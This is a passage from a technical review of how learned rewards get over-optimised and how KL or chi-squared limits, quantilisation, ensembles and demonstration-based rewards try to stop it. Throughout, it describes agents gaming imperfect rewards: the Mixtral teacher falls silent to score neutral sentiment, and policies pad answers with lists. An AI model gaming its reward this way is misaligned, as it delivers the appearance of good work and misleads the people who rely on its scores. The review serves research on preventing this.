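The formula multiplies the initial policy's probabilities, so it can only redistribute probability among behaviours that policy already produces. It was less accurate for Luo and colleagues' main runs, which changed the whole policy and so allowed new behaviour to develop. It predicted that wrong-drawer openings would rise by 7.2 points under Robometer, and the measured rise over eight runs was 10.2 points. For a reward from a separate success classifier, it predicted that success would rise by 33 points, about twice the actual gain.

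Rare behaviour is also a problem because a small sample can miss it. If we add to the first drawer example an exploit that occurs in 0.5 per cent of attempts and has a learned reward of 1, a sample of 120 attempts has a 55 per cent chance of missing it. Yet the best policy uses the exploit 4 per cent of the time at β = 0.2 and 55 per cent of the time at β = 0.05.

Shang and colleagues' result that errors on very rare outputs are harmless holds only for a limited amount of training. The largest starting probability at which an output's error is harmless shrinks in proportion to exp(−10B²T), where T is the training time and B is the size of the largest feature vector that describes an output. If B is 1, each extra unit of time lowers this limit by a factor of about 22,000. A rare exploit that is harmless in a short run can therefore come to dominate the policy's outputs in a longer one.

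An agent that surpasses its demonstrator will usually develop behaviour that the first check could not cover, like the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' Reacher experiment. Repeating the check on the newest policy would help, because new behaviour may by then be common enough to appear in the sample. A pass of 512 attempts uses about a tenth of the resources of one of Luo and colleagues' training runs. Somebody still has to recognise the new behaviour as a fault, and it may not fit any category the developers listed.

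## Limiting how far the policy moves from a trusted one

A reward model is most reliable on behaviour similar to its training data, so developers often limit how far training can move the policy from a trusted one, usually a policy that imitates the expert. The limit has to allow some change, because an agent can't surpass the expert without behaving differently. Methods measure this distance differently, and the measure determines which exploits they block and which improvements they allow.

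### Early stopping and the geometry of Goodhart's law

The simplest limit is to stop training before true performance falls. Developers can't see the true reward, so they need another sign that performance is near its peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule from the geometry of achievable behaviour.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If we treat these frequencies as coordinates, every policy becomes a point. Together the points fill a solid with flat faces, and policies that never choose at random sit at its corners. To get a policy's return, we multiply each frequency by the matching reward and add the results. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and the return measures how far the policy lies in that direction. The learned and true rewards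 are two directions with an angle θ between them. If θ is zero, they rank all policies identically.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose a walker in a walled field has a learned reward that measures how far north it has gone, while the true reward measures progress in a direction 60 degrees east of north. In the open field, training moves the walker due north, and each metre adds cos 60°, or 0.5, to the true reward. When the walker reaches a wall, it can get further north only by following it. If the wall runs 60 degrees to either side of north, each metre along it adds 0.5 to the learned reward. Along a wall running 60 degrees west of north, the true reward falls by 0.5 per metre, because the walker is heading 120 degrees away from the true direction. Along a wall running 60 degrees east of north, the true reward rises by 1 per metre.

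The walls represent limits on behaviour, such as the fact that no action's frequency can fall below zero. Training can reach many of them in turn. Karwowski and colleagues proved that on the steepest route, the learned reward rises more slowly after each turn, and they expect most training algorithms to follow roughly that route. Their rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in learned return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R‖

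where the distance is the straight line between the two occupancy measures. ‖R‖ is the length of the learned reward, counting only the part that affects how policies compare, and it equals the largest possible gain per unit of distance. In the field ‖R‖ is 1 and sin 60° is 0.87, so the walker stops at either wall, where the gain drops to 0.5. At the western wall this avoids a loss. At the eastern wall it gives up a large improvement, but the learned reward contains no information about which side of north the true direction lies on.

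The rule picks whichever policy along the route has the best worst-case true return over all true rewards within θ of the learned one. Karwowski and colleagues tested it in grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and randomly generated ones with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards, took one of each pair as the true reward, and blended the two in varying proportions to make imperfect rewards for training. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment's type and size. The loss was smaller when θ was small. A reward model's errors are not random blends, so 19.3 per cent is a poor guide to how often learned rewards fail.

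The rule also needs an upper limit on θ. If developers set this limit too low, the rule may give no protection. They could estimate θ by having experts judge a varied sample of behaviour, but accuracy on the demonstrations is not enough, for the reasons given earlier. Estimating the occupancy measures also takes a lot of computation in large environments.

The theorem behind the rule holds for any two policies, so developers could use it to compare the agent with the expert. If the agent's learned return exceeds the expert's by at least sin θ × ‖R‖ per unit of distance between them, no true reward within θ ranks the expert higher. The agent needs 17 per cent of the largest possible gain for that distance when θ is 10 degrees, and 87 per cent when θ is 60 degrees. If training starts from an expert who never acts at random, even the first step can lower the true reward, because that expert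 sits at a corner, where the step can run along a wall.

### KL penalties and the tails of the error

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treated the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. They found that whether a KL penalty guarantees a good result depends on how often the error is extremely large.

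A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of t. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy, except that with probability 10/t its output has a learned reward above t. This adds roughly 10 or more to the average learned reward, whatever the value of t. The table shows the KL divergence this change requires when the reference policy's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

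| Threshold, t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in learned reward approaches zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average learned reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, so if the true reward is light-tailed, its average true reward ends up no higher than the reference policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although a failure to improve the true reward need not be a disaster. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on the algorithm.

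They also proved that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Under these conditions, an agent could far surpass its expert.

Even light-tailed errors in the reward model can limit how far optimisation improves true quality if they aren't independent of it. In an example adapted from theirs, true quality is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exact except on mediocre outputs, those with a true quality between −1 and 1. Its errors there average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. An output with a learned reward above 5 is then over 10,000 times more likely to be a mediocre one with a large positive error than one whose true quality is above 5. Selecting for ever higher learned rewards therefore can't raise the average true quality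 much above 1.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward distributions of two public reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Pythia's rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random strings were also Gaussian. They then searched for strings that Starling scores too highly. If Llama were changed to produce the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time, its KL divergence from the original model would be about 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

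These results suggest that heavy tails are not the usual problem in current systems, though the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. They also don't explain why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since light-tailed, independent errors would not cause a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on true quality, as they do in the counterexample. If so, a KL penalty alone can't guarantee a good result even when the tails are light. A bounded reward rules out heavy tails but can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a moderate one.

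### A reference policy that only predicts the expert

Even a strict KL limit is only as good as its reference policy. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to a policy trained to predict a trusted person's actions gives weak protection in novel situations.

Suppose the boat-racing expert never turns into the lagoon, but an imitation policy gives that turn a probability of 0.1 per cent because it was trained on too little data to rule the turn out. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, since the KL divergence from expert to imitation, KL(expert ‖ imitation), is only 0.001 nats. If an agent always turns in, KL(agent ‖ imitation) is 6.9 nats, which is within a budget of 10 nats, but KL(agent ‖ expert) is infinite. Safety depends on KL(agent ‖ expert), which can be infinite even when imitation training has kept KL(expert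 ‖ imitation) small and the agent is close to the imitation.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives a weight to every program that might describe the expert, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Adding a clause to a program that imitates the expert faithfully can make it switch to maximising the learned reward once a particular event occurs. Until that event occurs, the original and altered programs fit the data equally well. If the clause takes 20 bits, the altered program keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight. An agent that makes the switch therefore stays within 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, of the imitator for the rest of its run, however long that is.

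More demonstrations help little because they rule out switches in behaviour only at events that have already happened, and there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

To test part of the argument, the researchers trained an agent on top of the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a 256-token conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another network scored the student's replies for positive sentiment, and that score was the agent's reward. The policy's design prevented it from exceeding a total KL budget. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. An empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5, and the agent also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit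 in more replies. Ten nats was too small a budget for the agent to drop the blank lines, and it fell silent less consistently.

Most of the divergence came at the start. Once the conversation contained a few silent turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, silence was at least as common, although the average divergence per token was lower. A policy's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average divergence per token stays small. GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified Mixtral's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent.

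A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the reference does once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. However, the failure began with a poor reward, and no run paired that reward with a better anchor. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can leave human-like behaviour within a small budget, but not how much a better anchor would help.

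The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with probability equal to the remainder. The table shows an example with three models.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
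|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left fork | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Right fork | 30% | 39.9% | 18% | 18% |
| Lagoon | 0% | 0.1% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 22% |

If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then also within that divergence of the expert. The imitator's requests for help become rare over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

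The exact method is impossible to compute, and nobody has tested an approximation with this kind of training. It also limits how far an agent can surpass its expert. The method forbids the lagoon if even one plausible model gives it zero probability, and it would forbid a brilliant short cut that no demonstration contains for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and expect performance somewhat above human level rather than the best possible.

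### A reference policy cloned from few demonstrations

Cohen and colleagues worry about an imitator that is too open-minded, but a reference policy can also be too certain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied robots whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint. Their cloned policy outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, with a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. If the agent's mean is μ, the KL divergence includes the term

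(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

When the two means differ by 0.5, this term is 0.5 nats if σ₀ is 0.5, but 50 nats if σ₀ is 0.05. The penalty's pull on the agent's actions also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀².

A good reference policy would be uncertain in situations far from the demonstrations. The researchers found that networks cloned by the standard method instead became more certain there, with σ₀ shrinking towards zero. The penalty therefore pulls the agent hardest towards the clone's actions where no demonstrations support them. This makes training unstable and stops the agent from improving on the expert in unfamiliar situations.

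They showed the effect with a simulated five-fingered hand that had to open a door, using 25 demonstrations and a true reward for success. They compared several reference policies that differed only in their uncertainty. The policies' mean actions were identical and, on their own, succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. When a neural network supplied the uncertainty, the trained agent succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time and eventually got worse. When a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, supplied it, success reached nearly 100 per cent. Neither averaging several networks nor setting a minimum for σ₀ solved the problem.

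With 15,000 data points, the Gaussian process takes 47 seconds per training epoch instead of 12, but it needs few demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, one demonstration worked as well as 15. The agents trained on the true reward, so over-optimisation of a learned reward can't explain the failures. Keeping the agents close to a bad reference policy was enough on its own to hold them below the expert.

### Constraints on the states a policy visits

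Small changes to each action can add up to a large change in the states an agent reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues found this in a simulation of insulin dosing, where the written reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. They therefore limit the change in the occupancy measure, which is how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

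Their argument uses r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. If G is the policy's gain in proxy return over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward, they proved that

gain in true return ≥ (1/r) × ( G − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

with the true gain measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The quantity χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average over the new policy's behaviour of

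(new frequency / base frequency) − 1

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy return rises by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 2.25, the true return must rise by at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.5) / 0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true return may have fallen.

This condition closely resembles Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. The correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true rewards, so √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle, and √χ² acts as the distance from the base policy. Both results guarantee an improvement when the gain in learned reward per unit of distance is at least this sine. Laidlaw and colleagues' version is more practical, because r depends only on the base policy's behaviour, which people can sample and judge.

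The chi-squared divergence also penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. Suppose the base policy visits a state once in a million steps and the agent visits it in 1 per cent of steps, a 10,000-fold increase. This adds about 0.09 (0.01 × ln 10,000) to the KL divergence but 100 (0.01 × 10,000) to χ². If the learned reward has a finite variance under the base policy, the gain in learned reward can't exceed √χ² standard deviations, so a chi-squared limit blocks the low-KL exploits in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

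To estimate the frequency ratios, Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, much as GAIL does, to separate the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. The table shows median true rewards over five runs, using the best strength for each penalty, and higher is better. For the language model, the proxy was a small reward model and the true reward was a larger one. The other proxies were hand-written.

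| Environment | Base policy | No limit | KL over actions | χ² over states | χ² over states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −2.18 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −54.7 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
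| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | 16.94 | – |

For a language model that gives a single answer, limiting actions is the same as limiting visited states, so the limits differ only in whether they use KL or chi-squared. In the other settings, a chi-squared limit on states and actions jointly always did better than a KL limit on actions. The chi-squared limit achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward did in traffic, where the base policy imitates human drivers, but little of the possible improvement in the pandemic simulation.

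The evidence for measuring visited states is stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared. In glucose monitoring, KL over states and actions scored −48.9, so nearly all the improvement came from changing what the penalty measured. KL over states alone had the best pandemic result, −10.24. Chi-squared made a large difference in tomato watering, where KL over states and actions scored only 6.86. The table's scores are also optimistic for every penalty, because choosing the best strength requires the true reward.

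Under this limit, an agent can still beat its base policy by repeating that policy's best behaviour more often. The chi-squared divergence becomes infinite if the agent reaches a state that the base policy never visits, so the guarantee does not cover entirely new behaviour.

### Quantilisation

A quantiliser limits how much more likely any action can become than it is under the trusted policy. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to maximising. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

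The method ranks the trusted policy's actions by learned reward, keeps the best fraction q of them, and samples from these in the same proportions as the trusted policy does. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted policy. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-rated action that the trusted policy could take.

If p₀(a) is the trusted policy's probability of action a, the quantiliser's probability p(a) is either zero or at most p₀(a)/q, because sampling from a fraction q of the distribution scales the remaining probabilities up by 1/q. Let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, with c never negative. Then

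Σ p(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p₀(a) c(a)

so expected harm grows at most by a factor of 1/q. If the trusted policy causes harm 0.1 per cent of the time and q is 1 per cent, the quantiliser causes harm at most 10 per cent of the time. It reaches 10 per cent only if the learned reward places every harmful action in the top 1 per cent.

This guarantee needs no assumption about the reward's accuracy or the shape of its errors, and it holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. A KL limit gives a much weaker guarantee. With q at 1 per cent, the quantiliser moves at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the trusted policy, but other policies within 4.6 nats could cause the same harm about 75 per cent of the time. Best-of-n sampling has a guarantee similar to the quantiliser's, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as the trusted policy does. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on expected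 harm as a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent.

A quantiliser can beat the expert if the expert's performance varies. Suppose an expert's lap times follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, and the learned reward ranks them correctly. The fastest 1 per cent of laps are on average 2.67 standard deviations below the mean, so a quantiliser that samples from them averages 54.7 seconds. It can't use a route the expert never takes. If an exploit makes up 1 per cent of the trusted policy's behaviour and has the highest learned reward, this quantiliser will always choose the exploit.

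The guarantee also weakens in long tasks. If the agent quantilises at 1 per cent separately in each of ten decisions, a harmful sequence can become 100¹⁰ times as likely. To keep the factor at 100 for the whole task, the agent must either choose among complete plans or choose from the best 63 per cent of actions at each decision, since 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01. Choosing so leniently at each step leaves little room to improve. The guarantee also depends on the imitation policy's rate of harm, which may be higher than the expert's. If that rate is 2 per cent, a q of 1 per cent provides no guarantee, because the limit is 200 per cent.

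### Fixed rewards and limited capability

All these limits restrict what an agent can do with an imperfect reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a highly capable agent needs such a restriction if its reward is fixed and depends only on outcomes, because specifying a safe reward of this kind would take an impractical amount of information.

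Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the true value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the reward. For a humanoid robot, this would be something like an untrained network, which falls over and does little harm. The second is the true value that results when an expert optimiser fully maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. They assume this value is far lower, since most arrangements of the world are bad for people. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

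Their first theorem gives the least information, in bits, that the learned reward must contain about the true reward to stay above the threshold V:

bits ≥ (1/A) × KL( V ‖ B )

Here A is the highest expected chance that a fully informed agent can bring about any single outcome. B is the value from maximising an unrelated reward, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The KL term is the divergence, in bits, between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V and B. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/A appears because a safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

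If V is 0.5, B is one in a million and A is one in a billion, the KL term is about 9 bits and the total is 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. A comparison between two attempts supplies at most one bit, so at least 9 billion comparisons would be needed. Written text can supply many more bits per item, and a gigabyte of it is little by the standards of language model training, so the task would not be hopeless with these values. For an agent that maintains a company's software, however, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

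The theorem depends on several strong assumptions. One is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about a nearly identical one. But learned rewards do generalise, as T-REX's reward for Breakout did. A second theorem lets outcomes in the same known group share a reward, and A then becomes the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may be no larger than before, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

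The minimum depends heavily on that claim. Suppose a group contains a billion outcomes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is still one in a billion if they are all possible or impossible together, but 63 per cent if each is possible independently of the others. With the same V and B, independence lowers the minimum from 9 billion bits to about 14. Real outcomes probably lie somewhere between these extremes. A minimum of 14 bits would not mean that 14 bits are enough, but the theorem would no longer show that a safe reward is impractical.

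The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is achievable, and that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for its reward. Current agents fall well short of such knowledge and optimisation, and many keep fixed parameters after training instead of continuing to maximise a reward. Experimental evidence on capability is mixed. Larger agents did worse on the true reward in some of Pan and colleagues' simulations and better in others, but none of them had complete knowledge of its environment. The argument is therefore best read as a warning about much more capable systems.

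Marklund and colleagues also proved that, given any amount of information, however small, there is a learned reward that improves on the best uninformed policy if a KL penalty limits optimisation by the right amount. They call this result Goldilocks' law. The proof assumes only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. It does not show how to find the right penalty for a reward that developers already have.

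A penalty for departing from a trusted policy depends on the agent's actions, so it falls outside Marklund and colleagues' definition of an outcome-based reward. Their two theorems also don't cover feedback that changes the reward during training, because they assume that the designers fix the reward before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual feedback as a way to reduce the risk without giving up capability, but leave open when it would work. It worked in the Atari experiments because the annotator saw an exploit in recorded clips and then marked it down. This correction would come too late if the first exploit did irreversible damage.

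## Making the reward itself more cautious

A penalty on distance from a trusted policy discourages good changes along with bad ones. Developers can instead let the policy change freely and adjust the reward, so that a high score from one imperfect model is no longer enough to change the agent's behaviour. Some methods lower any reward that the data do not clearly support. Others use the demonstrations to set a target for the reward, but this can also keep the agent from surpassing the expert.

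### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a group of reward models that learn the same task from different random starting values. The models tend to agree about behaviour that the data cover well and to disagree about unfamiliar behaviour. A pessimistic rule lowers the reward where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the models' rewards:

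- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean − λ × the variance

The variance measures how far the models' rewards spread around their mean, and λ sets how much weight that spread gets. In this example, five models score a familiar behaviour and a new one, with λ = 0.5.

| Behaviour | Rewards from the five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
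| New | 2.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

Ranking by the mean selects the new behaviour, and the other two rules select the familiar one, whether or not the new behaviour is good. Pessimism avoids a loss of 0.6 if the new behaviour's true reward is 0.2, but gives up a gain of 1.1 if it is 1.9. The result also depends on λ. The variance is 0.74, so with λ = 0.1 the new behaviour would score 0.83 and be selected.

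Coste and colleagues used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. In one version, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved on a single model's final gold score by up to about 30 per cent when labels were clean and up to about 75 per cent when they were noisy. Averaging five networks had protected relearners in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid. Here, averaging still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, although the two pessimistic rules did not.

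Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to have a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance substantially. Pessimism therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before its true performance fell.

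This may be because maximising the mean drew the policy towards answers that only some of the models overrated. With noisy labels, the variance between models grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy maximised the mean, but by only about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. Four models worked nearly as well as five, while three were noticeably worse.

### Errors that all the models share

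Pessimism helps only if the reward models make different errors. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much reward models differ. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers to a prompt, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

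Reward models that shared a pretraining run had more errors in common. In a best-of-n test on summaries, those chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3 per cent, and one from five separate runs reached 90 per cent. Separate pretraining takes far more compute than repeated fine-tuning, and Coste and colleagues used only the latter.

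The minimum and the median also need a common scale, which rewards learned from comparisons lack because they have no natural zero. Suppose one model rates two answers 6 and 5, and another rates them −1 and 0. The minimum is −1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, so it depends only on the second model, because that model's numbers are lower. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

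In their experiments, the mean usually did as well as or better than the more cautious rules, and the minimum did worse overall. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller models on the summarising task. This fits Coste and colleagues' results, since their reward models were also small and caution mattered most when the labels were noisy.

Even ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs did not stop the policy from exploiting some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning on an ensemble, about 50 per cent of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length on another task, while those rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, every model in the ensemble rewarded the change. If five models score an exploit at 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0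 and 2.0, the minimum is 1.9 and the variance is only 0.004, so taking the minimum or penalising variance barely lowers the reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the networks may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An agent has to enter that region to surpass its expert. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are probably a better guide to practice than those of Coste and colleagues, because they come from real human preferences and from policies trained roughly to convergence. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models detected less over-optimisation than a separate language model did.

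*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a way to make a single reward model pessimistic without relying on disagreement between models. It uses rejection sampling, or best-of-n, to look for overrated answers. Training lowers the rewards of the selected answers while keeping the model's prediction error on the human comparisons small. An overrated answer can then lose its reward if nothing in the comparisons supports it. In principle, this could correct an error that a whole ensemble would share, such as the reward for lists. But a better answer of an unfamiliar kind also lacks this support, so it could lose its reward too.

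### The worst reward consistent with the expert

An ensemble samples a few of the rewards that fit the data. Maxmin learning considers all of them and looks for the policy whose worst result is best. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, write the reward as a weighted sum of known features and solve

max over π of ( min over w in W of w · μ(π) )

Here μ(π) lists how much of each feature the policy π collects, with later steps discounted, and w is a set of weights. W contains every w under which the expert's return is within ε of the best possible.

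In their example, there are two routes and two candidate rewards.

| Route | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| The alternative | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If ε is 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert, whose shortfall is 0 under reward 1 and 20 under reward 2. The maxmin agent takes the alternative route. Apprenticeship learning would keep the expert's route, because it compares the agent with the expert under each reward, and the alternative is 10 worse under reward 1. The maxmin agent therefore beats the expert by 20 if reward 2 is true, but does worse by 10 if reward 1 is true. Its guarantee applies to its own worst case, not to how well it does relative to the expert.

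The algorithm searches for such a policy by running a two-player game for T rounds. In each round, one player finds the best policy for the sum of the rewards chosen so far, and the other finds the consistent reward under which the policies chosen so far perform worst. Both add random noise. The agent then picks one of the T policies at random, and its worst-case return is, with high probability, within a constant divided by √T of the best achievable. Halving that margin takes four times as many rounds, each of which includes solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

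Huang and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with five kinds of terrain. The expert crossed a small grid with only four of them, and the agent then had to cross a much larger grid with all five. The agent favoured the same terrain as the expert and completely avoided the fifth kind. The expert had never crossed that terrain, so its reward weight could be anything from −1 to 1, and the worst case was always −1.

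For the same reason, the agent would avoid the fifth terrain even if it were the best road. More demonstrations can make the agent less cautious. In a second experiment, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, with an unfamiliar block on either side of its starting position. With demonstrations from an expert who had met only the left-hand block and kept away from it, the agent stayed in a narrow range between the two blocks. When the researchers added demonstrations from an expert who had passed the right-hand block, the agent moved further to the right.

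### Rewarding only what the expert has done

A stricter approach gives a high reward only to steps that resemble the expert's. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, do this with two neural networks. One has fixed random parameters and turns each situation and action into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers, but only on the expert's recorded steps, so its predictions are good near those steps and usually poor elsewhere. The reward is

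exp( −σ × prediction error )

If σ is 10, a step with an error of 0.01 earns 0.90 and a step with an error of 0.5 earns 0.007. The researchers choose σ so that most of the expert's steps earn close to 1.

The reward stays fixed while the agent trains, unlike GAIL's. With four demonstrations, the method scored 3,626 on Hopper, where GAIL scored 3,614, but only 3,072 on HalfCheetah, where GAIL scored 4,516. On HalfCheetah and Ant, it also had to start from a cloned policy. Wang and colleagues then tested it on a simulated road with obstacles, using one demonstration from a human driver. The table shows how far each policy drove without a collision.

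| Method | Average of five runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 795 | 1,576 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,033 | 1,956 |
| Random Expert Distillation | 4,825 | 7,485 |
| Human driver | 7,485 | 7,485 |

The learned reward was close to zero just before a collision, because the human driver had never been in that position. Adding a penalty for ending a run far from the expert's behaviour strengthened this effect. During GAIL training, by contrast, the agent often became unable to avoid an obstacle after the discriminator changed.

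A score of 7,485 means completing the track, so this test could not have shown an agent beating the driver. The reward would not encourage an agent to beat the driver either. If a driver sometimes takes 55 seconds and sometimes 65, the steps in both runs earn about the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the faster run. A 50-second run would earn less if it required unfamiliar steps. The reward can also fail to guide the agent if the expert acts very randomly. Wang and colleagues note that with unlimited data from an expert who tries every action in every situation, the reward would be the same everywhere.

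### Matching the demonstrations' reward

Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD) allows unfamiliar behaviour but removes the incentive to score higher than the expert. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replace the learned reward for an answer with

−( learned reward of the answer − learned reward of the demonstration )²

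where both answers respond to the same prompt. If the demonstration scores 2, an answer that scores 2 gets the maximum of 0, while answers that score 1 and 3 both get −1.

One experiment shows why the highest score can be the wrong target. The reward was the average log-probability that a language model gave to each word or word piece in a continuation of a Wikipedia article. Human text averaged −1.95. A policy that maximised the reward reached −0.19 by repeating the same passage, and a language model used as a judge classified only 1 per cent of its texts as human. RCfD averaged −1.94, and the judge classified 33 per cent of its texts as human, up from 20 per cent before training. However, adjusting how randomly the original model picked its words worked equally well.

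In another experiment, a policy completed film reviews, and the reward came from a classifier that detects positive opinions.

| Text | Learned reward | Judged positive | Judged natural |
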